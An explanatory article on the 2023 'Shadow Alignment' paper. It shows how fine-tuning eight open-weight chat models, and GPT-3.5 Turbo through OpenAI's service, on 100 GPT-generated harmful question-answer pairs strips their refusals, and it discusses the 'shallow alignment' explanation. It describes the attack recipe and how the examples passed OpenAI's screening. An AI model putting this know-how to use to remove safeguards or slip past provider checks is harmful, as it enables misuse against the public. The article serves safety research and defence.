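# "Shadow Alignment" (2023): how a small fine-tune removes the safety training of open-weight language models

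## What did the paper set out to test?

*Shadow Alignment* (2023), by Yang, Wang and colleagues, tested how easily someone can remove the safety training of a language model whose parameters are public. The seven researchers worked at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They took eight chat models that normally refuse many harmful requests and trained each a little further on 100 harmful questions with answers. The models then answered almost every harmful question in the test and kept most of their ordinary abilities. "Alignment" means making a model behave as its developers intend, and the researchers called the same kind of training "shadow alignment" when it is used for the opposite purpose.

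### How a language model learns to refuse

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, determine the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Developers set these weights in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, they run enormous amounts of text through the model, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant, because a question in ordinary text is often followed by another question instead of an answer.

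Two further kinds of training turn a base model into a chat model. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on sample requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same request and pick the best one. The developer trains a separate scoring model to predict their choices, then trains the chat model to give responses that score well.

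Safety training uses the same two methods, supervised training and RLHF. The developer includes harmful requests among the examples, and the "good" response to those is a refusal, usually a sentence or two long. This can be a large effort. Yang and colleagues report that Meta put the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 through five rounds of supervised training and RLHF on about 100,000 examples.

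Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. The authors used its plainest form, which has a single objective:

minimise −Σ log p(answer | question)

Here p(answer | question) is the probability that the model, given the question, produces the sample answer word for word. The sum runs over all the question-answer pairs. Since a model produces an answer one word at a time, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum with one term per word. A word that the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance adds 6.9 to the total, while a word with a 1 in 2 chance adds only 0.7. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the total, which makes the sample answers more probable.

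No term in the formula depends on whether an answer is harmful. Training on dangerous questions paired with refusals makes the model more likely to refuse, and training on the same questions paired with compliant answers makes it more likely to comply. As complying becomes more likely, refusing becomes less likely, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one.

A few weeks before *Shadow Alignment* appeared, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) showed in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that a small amount of fine-tuning data could have the opposite effect and make models safer. They added a few hundred safety demonstrations, about 3% of the total, to the fine-tuning data of models such as Meta's original LLaMA. The models became substantially safer without becoming much less capable on standard benchmarks. With too many such examples, the models also refused harmless questions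 that merely looked dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

Training on harmful examples would almost certainly make a model more willing to answer harmful questions, but it was unclear how far a handful of them could override safety training on a thousand times as many examples. It was also unclear whether a model that had learned to answer on some harmful subjects would answer on others, and whether it would still be useful afterwards. The researchers counted usefulness as part of success, because a model that complies with everything but can no longer hold a sensible conversation is of little value to someone who wants to misuse it. They therefore planned to measure general ability alongside the violation rate, the share of harmful test questions that a model answers instead of refusing. They also planned to check whether training on single English questions would carry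 over to longer conversations and to Chinese and French.

### An attacker who holds the weights

Most people use language models through a hosted service, sending text to a model whose weights stay on the company's computers. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) notes that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run, adapt and pass on, and the developer cannot recall it.

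A threat model states who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. In *Shadow Alignment*, the attacker has a copy of the model's weights and can change them, which removes most of a developer's usual defences. A company that hosts a model can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but it can't do any of this for a copy on somebody else's machine. Only the safety training remains in that copy, because it is part of the weights, and the attacker can change those. The attacker also needs little money, since *Shadow Alignment* reports that the attack takes about one hour on a single graphics processor.

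Removing safety training by fine-tuning is a different threat from the better-known "jailbreak", in which a user leaves the model unchanged and searches for a wording that gets past its refusals. Developers can patch a jailbreak in a hosted model once they learn of it, but someone who has fine-tuned a private copy needs no special wording and has no reason to install the developer's next update. Safety training restricts what a model does when people use it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues noted in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2024) that it does not cover the risks that arise when those people can also fine-tune the model.

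Some companies offer an option between hosting a model and releasing its weights. They keep the weights but let customers fine-tune the model online with their own examples, so the developer can still inspect the examples and the results. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who commented on the paper within weeks in Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs* (2023), thought this position more awkward for a company than releasing the weights. In Lambert's view, Meta's responsibility for Llama should end once an outsider has fine-tuned it and has to find the means to run it, whereas OpenAI stays responsible because it provides the training tools and runs the model. *Shadow Alignment* originally tested only downloadable models. The authors later added a test of OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo in response to reviewers.

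Yang and colleagues tested whether a model's refusals would hold against an attacker who only wants the model to stop refusing and is content with the abilities it already has. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) also starts from the premise that outsiders will fine-tune a released model for harm, but it assumes a much more ambitious attacker. To estimate how much dangerous ability such an attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI's staff trained their own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, with web browsing for the biology tasks.

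### Eight chat models from five organisations

The authors chose to attack chat models rather than base models, which have had no dedicated safety training, for two reasons. Base models lack the conversational skill to follow instructions well, so chat models are easier to misuse. Attacking a base model also wouldn't show whether safety training withstands tampering, which is what the paper set out to test. With a chat model, the attacker keeps the benefit of the developer's expensive training in helpfulness and only has to remove the refusals.

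| Organisation | Models | Safety training examples, as the authors list them |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100,000 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon-7B-Instruct | unknown |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | InternLM-7B-Chat | 70,000 |
| Baichuan | Baichuan 2-7B-Chat, Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | 200,000 |
| Large Model Systems Organization | Vicuna-7B-V1.5, Vicuna-13B-V1.5 | 125,000 |

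The labels 7B and 13B stand for seven and thirteen billion parameters, so all eight models were small even by the standards of 2023. One of them, InternLM, came from a laboratory where some of the authors worked. The number of developers matters more to the argument than the number of models, because a weakness shared by five organisations' models is unlikely to come from one team's careless safety training. The eight models were not equally well guarded, though, and some answered a fair share of the harmful test questions before anyone had tampered with them.

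### Building the questions and answers

The authors used OpenAI models to generate almost all of the harmful material. They took the 13 categories of use that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited at the time and had a newer model list questions in each category that it would refuse to answer. After removing duplicates, they had 11,692 questions. An older model with weaker safeguards then supplied the answers.

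The sets drawn from this pool had to be small but varied, and a random draw of 100 might contain many near-copies of the same question. "Shadow Alignment" instead used clustering, a standard technique that groups texts by similarity of meaning, and picked from different groups. It used sets of 50, 100, 500 and 2,000 pairs, which showed how the effect grew with the number of examples. A separate experiment kept the number at 100 and varied how many categories the examples came from, between two and ten.

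Training covered at most ten of the 13 categories because the authors kept the other three for the test, which had 200 questions. This makes the test considerably harder than one with new questions on familiar subjects. A model might learn from examples about fraud to answer questions about fraud, and still refuse everything else. If it also answers questions in a category that was not in its training, then the fine-tuning has changed something more general than its response to particular topics.

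Two features of the design limit what the test can show. First, the questions all came from the same source, so the training and test sets differ in subject but probably resemble each other in style. Questions from real people, with their slang, mistakes and half-explained purposes, might have given somewhat different results. Second, OpenAI's policy is broad. It covers malware, weapons development and the promotion of self-harm, but also gambling, plagiarism, political campaign material and legal advice tailored to a person's case. The violation rate counts answers in all these categories equally, though only some would put anyone in danger. The eight models also came from other developers with their own rules, which may be part of the reason some of them answered a number of these questions from the start.

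### Publication and the claim to be first

The paper was posted as a preprint, before peer review, on 4 October 2023. By late November it was under review on OpenReview, a website where anyone can read referees' comments and authors' replies. According to a news story from that month, *Generative AI can easily be made malicious despite guardrails, say scholars* (2023), reviewers wanted to know how the method differed from earlier attacks and whether it was relevant to closed models such as GPT-4. Yang and colleagues ran the extra experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo in response to the second question. The abstract they later submitted for a poster therefore lists nine models from six organisations, compared with eight from five in the preprint.

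They presented that poster on 11 May 2024 at a workshop on secure and trustworthy language models (SeT LLM). The workshop was part of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in machine learning. The rules on the workshop's website limited submissions to four pages of main text, required anonymous review, and ruled out formal proceedings and the publication of reviews. Submissions closed on 19 February 2024, so the reviews that the press had reported in November belong to an earlier submission of the paper.

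In the OpenReview discussion, the authors wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were "the first to prove" that someone could easily remove the safeguards RLHF puts in place. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that a parallel paper by Qi and colleagues reached a very similar conclusion and came out one day later. He regarded the coincidence as good evidence for both.

Yang and colleagues also distinguished their attack from older backdoor attacks, in which someone adds examples to a model's training data that tie bad behaviour to a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model behaves normally until a request contains the trigger. They told the paper's reviewers that backdoor attacks work only with certain triggers, while theirs "works for any harmful inputs". A test of 200 questions can't establish "any", but the distinction is sound. A backdoor is useful against a model that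 other people rely on, because the attacker has to hide the tampering from them. Someone who fine-tunes a private copy for personal use has nobody to hide it from, so they don't need a trigger.

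## What did 100 examples change, and how strong is the evidence?

After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, all eight models answered at least 98% of the harmful test questions, up from between 0% and about 25%. Their average scores on six standard tests of general ability changed by less than three points.

| Model | Violation rate before | Violation rate after | Ability average before | Ability average after |
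|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 98.5% | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 99.5% | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 25.5% | 99.0% | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| InternLM-7B-Chat | 14.0% | 99.0% | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Baichuan 2-7B-Chat | 18.0% | 98.0% | 49.1 | 48.4 |
| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | 19.0% | 99.5% | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Vicuna-7B-V1.5 | 18.0% | 99.5% | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Vicuna-13B-V1.5 | 8.0% | 98.5% | 55.1 | 55.0 |

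All 200 test questions were about illegal activity, hate speech or malware, the three categories that Yang and colleagues had kept out of training. Questions about the milder parts of OpenAI's policy therefore do not inflate these rates. Models sometimes began by refusing and then answered anyway, which complicated the count of refusals. The researchers first filtered the responses with text rules and then checked the remaining ones by hand.

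### Llama-2-13B-Chat on 200 questions

"Shadow Alignment" studied one model, Llama-2-13B-Chat, in more detail. Before fine-tuning, it answered none of the 200 questions. After training on 50 examples it answered 186 (93.0%), after 100 it answered 199 (99.5%), and after 500 or 2,000 it answered all of them. Most of the change had happened by 50 examples, and the paper tested no smaller set, so 100 is a convenient number rather than a threshold. Larger sets added only one more answered question, and the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell as the training set grew.

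A test of 200 questions leaves some uncertainty about the true rates. A model that answers 1.5% of all questions of this kind would still refuse all 200 about 5% of the time (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05), so "0.0%" in the table means "probably below 1.5%". By the same reasoning, 199 answers out of 200 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 97.6%, and 186 with a rate from about 89% to 96%.

These margins are tiny compared with a change from 0 to 199, but they matter more when comparing the models with one another. Baichuan 2-7B, at 98.0%, and Llama-2-13B, at 99.5%, differ by three questions, so the order of the models after fine-tuning is not meaningful.

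The calculation accounts only for chance in which test questions were chosen. Yang and colleagues generated the answers three times and averaged the results, but they did not report repeating the training with a different 100 examples. Even so, a lucky choice of examples is unlikely to explain the result, since the sets of 50, 500 and 2,000 had much the same effect.

### Did the models stay useful?

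The six ability tests covered factual knowledge, school maths problems, hard reasoning puzzles, questions in 11 languages, reading comprehension and everyday physical common sense. Llama-2-13B's average fell by 0.7 points. Its largest loss was in maths, from 43.1 to 40.6.

Maths scores fell in seven of the eight models, by up to three points. The exception was Falcon, which solved only about 4% of the problems both before and after fine-tuning. If the changes were due to chance, seven or more of the eight scores would fall about 4% of the time, so the fine-tuning probably did slightly weaken multi-step calculation, though the averages don't show it. The averages also don't show some larger changes in individual models, such as Baichuan 2-7B's gain of eight points on the reasoning puzzles and loss of six on common sense.

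*Shadow Alignment* describes the changes as negligible on most tasks. It suggests that the gains occurred because safety training had held back some of the models' abilities and the fine-tuning released them. The developers' measurements give this idea little support. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained six versions of the model with anything from none to all of its safety data, and the average helpfulness score stayed constant. *Baichuan 2* (2023) also reports that safety training left helpfulness largely unchanged. Both teams measured the quality of responses, not performance on reasoning puzzles, so the idea could still be right for some tasks. But it doesn't explain why the same model improved on one test and got worse on another.

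Standard tests consist largely of short answers and multiple-choice questions, so a model can do well on them and still be poor at conversation. Yang and colleagues therefore also gave the models 780 ordinary requests from four public collections. They had GPT-4 compare the responses from before and after tampering, and also scored the responses with a separate model trained to predict human ratings. Neither comparison showed an obvious difference. GPT-4 is a reasonable judge here because it agreed with a human annotator 95% of the time on one of the collections.

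### Longer conversations and other languages

Two annotators tested whether training on single questions would affect whole conversations. They took 30 held-out questions that the tampered model had already answered and continued each exchange for up to four turns. After the second turn, 28 of the 30 conversations were still unsafe, and the share fell slightly at the third and fourth turns. With so few conversations, the second-turn result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 78% and 99%. The authors guessed that the model kept the conversational skill its developer had given it, while the fine-tuning changed what it would talk about.

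For the language test, "Shadow Alignment" translated the 200 questions with Google Translate and gave them to the two 13-billion-parameter models from Meta and Baichuan.

| Model | Chinese, before | Chinese, after | French, before | French, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 19.5% | 98.5% | 19.0% | 92.5% |
| Baichuan 2-13B-Chat | 7.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% | 97.0% |

The paper's text and table give different starting rates. In the text, Llama's rate rises from 19.0% to 98.5% in Chinese and from 17.5% to 92.5% in French. In the table, 19.0% is Llama's starting rate in French and 17.5% is Baichuan's. The table also wrongly lists Llama's increase in French as 1.9 times, when 92.5 divided by 19.0 is 4.9. Neither mistake affects the conclusion, because every starting rate in the table is below 20% and every rate after fine-tuning is at least 88%.

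Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-13B-Chat refused every question in English but answered almost a fifth of the same questions in Chinese and French. English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's pretraining text, while French made up 0.16% and Chinese 0.13%. Meta's annotators wrote some of their adversarial prompts in other languages, but the model's refusals evidently carried over to those languages less well than its ability to respond.

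Some of those early "violations" may also be artefacts of how responses were scored. In one French example from the paper's appendix, the Llama model, before the fine-tune, starts by offering help, switches to English halfway through and ends by declining the request. "Shadow Alignment" does not explain how such cases were scored.

Baichuan's model showed the opposite pattern. It refused most reliably in Chinese before the fine-tuning, and afterwards it still refused 24 of the 200 questions in Chinese, more than any other model did in any language with 100 examples. Training in English did not entirely undo refusals in Chinese, at least in a model whose developer worked in both languages.

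### GPT-3.5 Turbo

In a reply to their reviewers, quoted in *Generative AI can easily be made malicious despite guardrails, say scholars*, the authors describe the additional test on a hosted model. They uploaded the same 100 examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service and asked the resulting model the same 200 questions. It answered 197 of them (98.5%). OpenAI had promised to screen customers' training data but had published no details of how, and the 100 examples passed the screening. The authors said they would report the problem to OpenAI.

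There is less evidence for this result than for the other eight. The quoted note has no violation rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo before fine-tuning, no ability scores and no human ratings. The result still shows that keeping the weights private was not enough to protect the safety training while customers could fine-tune the model. A 2024 policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, concluded from findings like this that closed models that customers can fine-tune are "much closer" in risk to open models than to closed models that they can't fine-tune.

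The 98.5% measures only OpenAI's defences in the autumn of 2023, because OpenAI can change its screening at any time. The figures for the downloadable models will hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy of those models.

### How much safety training was there to remove?

The paper's results table lists "safety data" beside each model. For some models, it is sound to compare the 100 harmful examples with these figures of 100,000 or more. Meta used 100,000 safety examples alongside about 900,000 examples for helpfulness. Baichuan's figure of 200,000, however, refers to attack prompts, which a team of 50 contractors produced under the guidance of ten specialists.

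According to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*, Vicuna's 125,000 items are its entire fine-tuning data and consist of conversations that users had shared on a website called ShareGPT. *Baichuan 2* describes the conversations used for an earlier Vicuna as ChatGPT output. Vicuna therefore probably learned to refuse by imitating refusals that happened to be in the chats, and nobody assembled the 125,000 examples to make it safe.

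Falcon had the highest violation rate before tampering, at 25.5%. The model's documentation, TII's *Falcon-7B-Instruct*, mentions training on a mixture of instruction and chat data and recommends that users develop their own guardrails. Removing such a model's refusals is a small achievement, because its developer had left most of the safety work to others.

The starting rates also depend on whose questions are in the test. In Baichuan's own 70,000-item safety test, Baichuan 2-13B-Chat gave safe responses 97.5% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Llama-2-13B-Chat. *Shadow Alignment* found the reverse order, with the Baichuan model answering 19% of the harmful questions and the Llama model none. Much of the gap in Baichuan's test came from a category called "sensitive topics", where Llama scored 53.4%. A starting rate of 18% or 19% therefore partly reflects a disagreement between developers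 about what a model should refuse.

The two Llama 2 models provide the strongest evidence in the paper because both refused all 200 questions at the start, and Meta documented how it had trained them to do so. In addition to supervised training and RLHF, Meta generated responses with an added instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained the model to give the same responses without the instruction. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the Llama models stopped refusing as completely as Falcon did.

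### What a violation rate does not measure

A model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer. In one response in the paper's appendix, the tampered Baichuan 2-13B describes types of nuclear weapons programme in terms too general to help anyone build anything. This response counts as a violation, just as working malware would. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, published in 2025 by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures compliance with harmful requests, accuracy and text quality separately.

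Yang and colleagues partly answered this objection. Two annotators rated the harm in the tampered model's responses on a five-point scale. They judged 76% of them extremely harmful, 18% very harmful, 4% moderately harmful and 2% slightly harmful. These ratings rule out the possibility that the model had stopped refusing but was producing only nonsense or harmless evasions. They are weaker evidence that the answers would work, because an answer can look extremely harmful to a layperson while being wrong in every detail that matters. The paper does not report whether the annotators had expertise in crime or computer security, or how often they agreed.

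Automatic scoring adds less evidence. The authors used OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates text between 0 and 1 for hate, harassment, violence and similar content. In the experiment that varied the number of example categories, the average score rose from 0.0138 with two to 0.0153 with ten. Both values are close to the bottom of the scale, although the human raters found extreme harm in three quarters of the answers they read. The tool probably misses calm, factual instructions for doing something illegal. The authors acknowledge that its scores are only approximate, and a difference this small is weak evidence about whether a wider range of examples makes the attack stronger.

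Another problem is that the training answers may have led "Shadow Alignment" to understate the danger. An older and weaker OpenAI model wrote them, typically in 150 to 200 words. The authors chose it because it would answer sensitive questions cheaply, and because machine-written text is more predictable than human writing and so less likely to damage the model during fine-tuning. But a model trained on such answers learns to be brief and vague as well as willing. Better examples might have produced more detailed answers from the same model.

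The three categories held back for the test also overlap with the ones used in training. Illegal activity was a test category, but fraud, most of which is illegal, was available for training. One of the paper's sample questions under "physical harm" is about breaking into a public utility's systems, which is close to the subject of malware. The models had to generalise to new questions, but the subjects were perhaps more familiar than the category names suggest.

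GPT-4 wrote both the training and the test questions, but tests with prompts from other sources partly check whether that mattered. "Shadow Alignment" also used four sets of prompts released by Bianchi and colleagues, including 178 on hate speech that experts had annotated, and 964 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection for measuring hateful language about social groups. Harmfulness increased with the amount of training data, and toxicity rose in all five models compared, thirtyfold in Llama-2-13B-Chat. The effect is therefore unlikely to be confined to questions in GPT-4's style. But harmfulness and toxicity were scored automatically, so the results can't show what share of these other prompts the models would have refused.

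"Shadow Alignment" tested models only up to 13 billion parameters because the available hardware could not handle larger ones. Model size has a clearer effect on how much harm a model could do than on whether it refuses. In FAR.AI's tests on Llama 3 models, dangerous abilities grew with model size once the safeguards were gone. Even if a small model from 2023 answers every request, its answers are limited by its knowledge.

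"Shadow Alignment" also lacks an easy comparison, in which the same models are fine-tuned on 100 harmless questions and answers. The experiment therefore shows that the 100 examples removed the refusals, but not how much of the effect came from their harmful content. Further training on any data without refusals might have produced some of it.

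## Did others find the same, and why is so little training enough?

Two other teams reported the same effect in October 2023, and one of them also fine-tuned on harmless data for comparison, which *Shadow Alignment* did not do. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, then asked it 330 new questions about uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. The share of seriously harmful responses rose from 0.3% to 80.0%. It reached 50.0% with 10 examples and 80.3% with 50, so the effect levelled off early, as it had for Yang and colleagues. The examples came from a collection of people's attempts to provoke a model into harmful answers, so the effect doesn't depend on training questions written by GPT-4.

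The same team also fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 ordinary requests and responses. One pass over it raised the rate of seriously harmful responses from 0.3% to 16.1%, and two other harmless collections raised it to 12.1% and 18.8%. People who adapt a chat model for an innocent purpose can therefore weaken its safety training without meaning to. But 100 harmful examples raised the rate about five times as much as Alpaca's 52,000 harmless ones, so most of the effect in *Shadow Alignment* probably came from the harmful content. The ratio is rough because the two runs used different training settings.

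Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, extended the result to the largest Llama 2 chat model, which was too large for Yang and colleagues' hardware. Lermen and colleagues used one graphics processor and spent less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95%), and the fine-tuned one refused five. Its scores on two tests of general ability rose by a point each. They also asked 103 questions about copyright, which their training data did not cover, and the overall refusal rate rose to 1.9%. That implies about a dozen refusals among the copyright questions, so the fine-tuning worked slightly less well on this new subject.

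The percentages in the three papers are not directly comparable. Yang and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't a refusal, even a useless one. Qi's team had GPT-4 rate each response's harm from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s, so a vague or partial answer did not count. Lermen's team looked for refusals, mostly by searching for stock phrases, and did not measure harm. Qi's stricter measure probably explains much of the gap between Yang's 98.5% and Qi's 80.0% on the same model. Yang's annotators rated 76% of the 13-billion-parameter Llama's responses extremely harmful, close to Qi's figure.

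Qi's paper got more attention than Yang's. Nathan Lambert guessed in Interconnects that, apart from the usual influence of affiliations and networks, this was because Yang's paper had no benchmark and no results from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In Qi's paper, using that service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers to the 330 questions from 1.8% to 91.8%.

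The attack also soon became faster. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing Llama 3's safety training in one minute for the 8-billion-parameter model and 30 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter model.

### The first few words of a reply

Lambert expected safety training to be easy to undo as long as developers spend thousands of times less computation on it than on pretraining. That difference makes the result less surprising, but it doesn't explain what 100 examples change inside a model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the Qi paper, took up that question. It proposed that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins, and called this "shallow" safety alignment.

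Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of the 330 harmful questions with one of two stock refusal phrases. When the researchers made the base version of the model begin its replies with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. People who start to refuse a request in writing rarely go on to fulfil it, and a model learns that pattern in pretraining. A developer can therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to begin its replies to harmful requests with a refusal.

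To see whether real safety training works this way, the researchers compared the chat model with its base version one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). They used a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

Here P(w) and Q(w) are the probabilities that the two models assign to w as the next token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is zero if the models agree exactly, and it grows as they diverge. Qi, Panda and colleagues gave both models the same harmful answers and calculated the divergence at each position. It was far larger at the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. The measurement doesn't separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of the chat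 training, but it fits another of their tests, in which the chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

They trace the pattern to how developers train for safety. In supervised training, nobody writes an example response that begins with harmful instructions and then turns into a refusal. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the chat model writes. Once the chat model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training doesn't correct what would follow one.

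### An invented example

The numbers in this table are made up. The table splits a harmful reply into two steps, the opening and everything after it, so the probability of the whole reply is the product of the two steps' probabilities.

| Invented model | Opens by complying | Continues, once it has opened that way | Gives the whole harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
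| After shallow safety training | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.0008 |
| Shallow training, then harmful fine-tuning | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| After deep safety training | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Deep training, then a change to the opening only | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

Shallow safety training makes the harmful reply 900 times less likely, and the model looks safe in ordinary use. But the whole improvement depends on the probability of the reply's opening, which is also what fine-tuning mainly changes. In the shallow model, the opening adds 6.9 to the loss that fine-tuning tries to lower and the continuation adds only 0.2, so about 97% of the loss comes from the opening.

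Qi, Panda and colleagues saw the same imbalance in Llama-2-7B-Chat when they fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples. The first few tokens had the highest losses and received the largest corrections, and the model's probabilities changed most there. The rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Fine-tuning on harmless data may weaken safety training in a similar way. A chat model is likely to begin an ordinary answer with a pleasantry, but the answers in many training collections don't, so the first tokens again receive the largest corrections. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis. It is consistent with the early jump on one collection of dialogue summaries, where the harmful rate reached 22.1% after ten updates and only 25.5% after more than 600.

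### Testing the explanation

If shallowness is the problem, deeper safety training should help. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, paired with replies that often begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful, and its usefulness fell only slightly.

| Test of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful responses, original model | Harmful responses, after deeper training |
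|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

Deeper training almost solved the problem of supplied openings but left the model vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. The invented example suggests that this is because the unlikely continuation adds 3.0 to the deep model's total, so an attacker's training raises the probability of the continuation as well as the opening. The experiment may understate the benefit of deeper training, because the researchers had to patch a finished model and could not repeat Meta's safety training from the start.

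A different test gives stronger evidence that the opening matters. Qi, Panda and colleagues changed the fine-tuning procedure so that it strongly resisted changes to the first five tokens and only weakly resisted changes to the rest. After training on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful responses was 4.6% with this constraint and 88.9% without it. When they made the constraint equally weak for all tokens, the rate was 86.2%. The protection also depended partly on starting the training gradually. Without the gradual start, the rate was 29.1%. The result supports the explanation, but it doesn't protect open-weight models, because someone who holds the weights would leave the constraint out.

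Later attacks show that the explanation is incomplete. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) reports a success rate of 92.11% on Llama-2-7B with the same kind of constraint in place. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning acts mostly on the opening words of a model's replies, but *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) found that fine-tuning can also defeat safety training without changing those words.

Researchers have also studied why safety training stays near the surface. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), the rest of a refusal follows almost automatically from its first words, so training has very little to correct in the later tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that this happens with every standard training method. If so, more training of the same kind would add little depth, but arranging the training differently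 might help. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages raised the average suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models were better at resisting response openings supplied to them.

More recent work such as *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats shallow safety training as an established fact about current models. But "shallow" describes their behaviour better than their internal workings. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signals of harm become clearer as a harmful reply goes on, when researchers read them at the special markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn. A model can thus continue a harmful text despite a strong internal signal that it is harmful.

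### Abilities that were there all along

A second explanation is the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no RLHF. Human judges found its responses as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

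Yang and colleagues cite LIMA for the idea that alignment triggers knowledge the model already has. If 1,000 examples can turn a base model into a useful assistant, it is less surprising that 100 can change which requests the assistant accepts. LIMA's training set also included 13 examples that partly or fully rejected a harmful request. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. This suggests that a handful of examples can also teach a model to refuse some harmful requests, though not very reliably.

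*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies similar reasoning to safety training. In its account, safety training makes harmful output less likely but doesn't remove the model's ability to produce it. An attacker then only has to get the model to answer harmful requests, without teaching it anything about malware or fraud.

Both explanations fit Yang's finding that models answered questions in categories they were not trained on. Refusals on all subjects begin with the same few phrases, so making those phrases less likely affects every subject. The model also already had the information it needed to answer. Both explanations also fit the small loss of general ability. Harmful fine-tuning barely changes the later part of a reply, where most of the content is, and 100 examples are too few to overwrite much of what a model learned from an enormous amount of text.

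The results in Chinese and French are harder to explain. A French refusal does not open with English words, so making English refusals less likely should not, by itself, remove French ones. Zhou's hypothesis explains why a model can answer in French, but not why training on English examples stops it from refusing in French. Refusals in different languages probably share some internal mechanism, but they may not share all of it, since Baichuan's model still refused some requests in Chinese after training in English.

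*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) lists several findings that could help explain why so little training is enough. One is that a single direction in a model's internal activations can control refusal, and another is that safety depends on a small fraction of the model's neurons. There is also a theoretical argument that further training pulls an aligned model back towards what it learned in pretraining. None of these rules out the shallow account. For example, a single internal direction could determine whether a reply opens with a refusal.

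Critics have mostly attacked the broad form of Zhou's hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis doesn't precisely define terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", so supporters and opponents can argue about different things. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that experiments with few examples show only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that the evidence fits the hypothesis in selected models but does not show that training after pretraining changes only style. *Shadow Alignment* relies only on the much weaker claim that refusals are easier to change than abilities, which its results directly support.

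### Newer models and stronger tests

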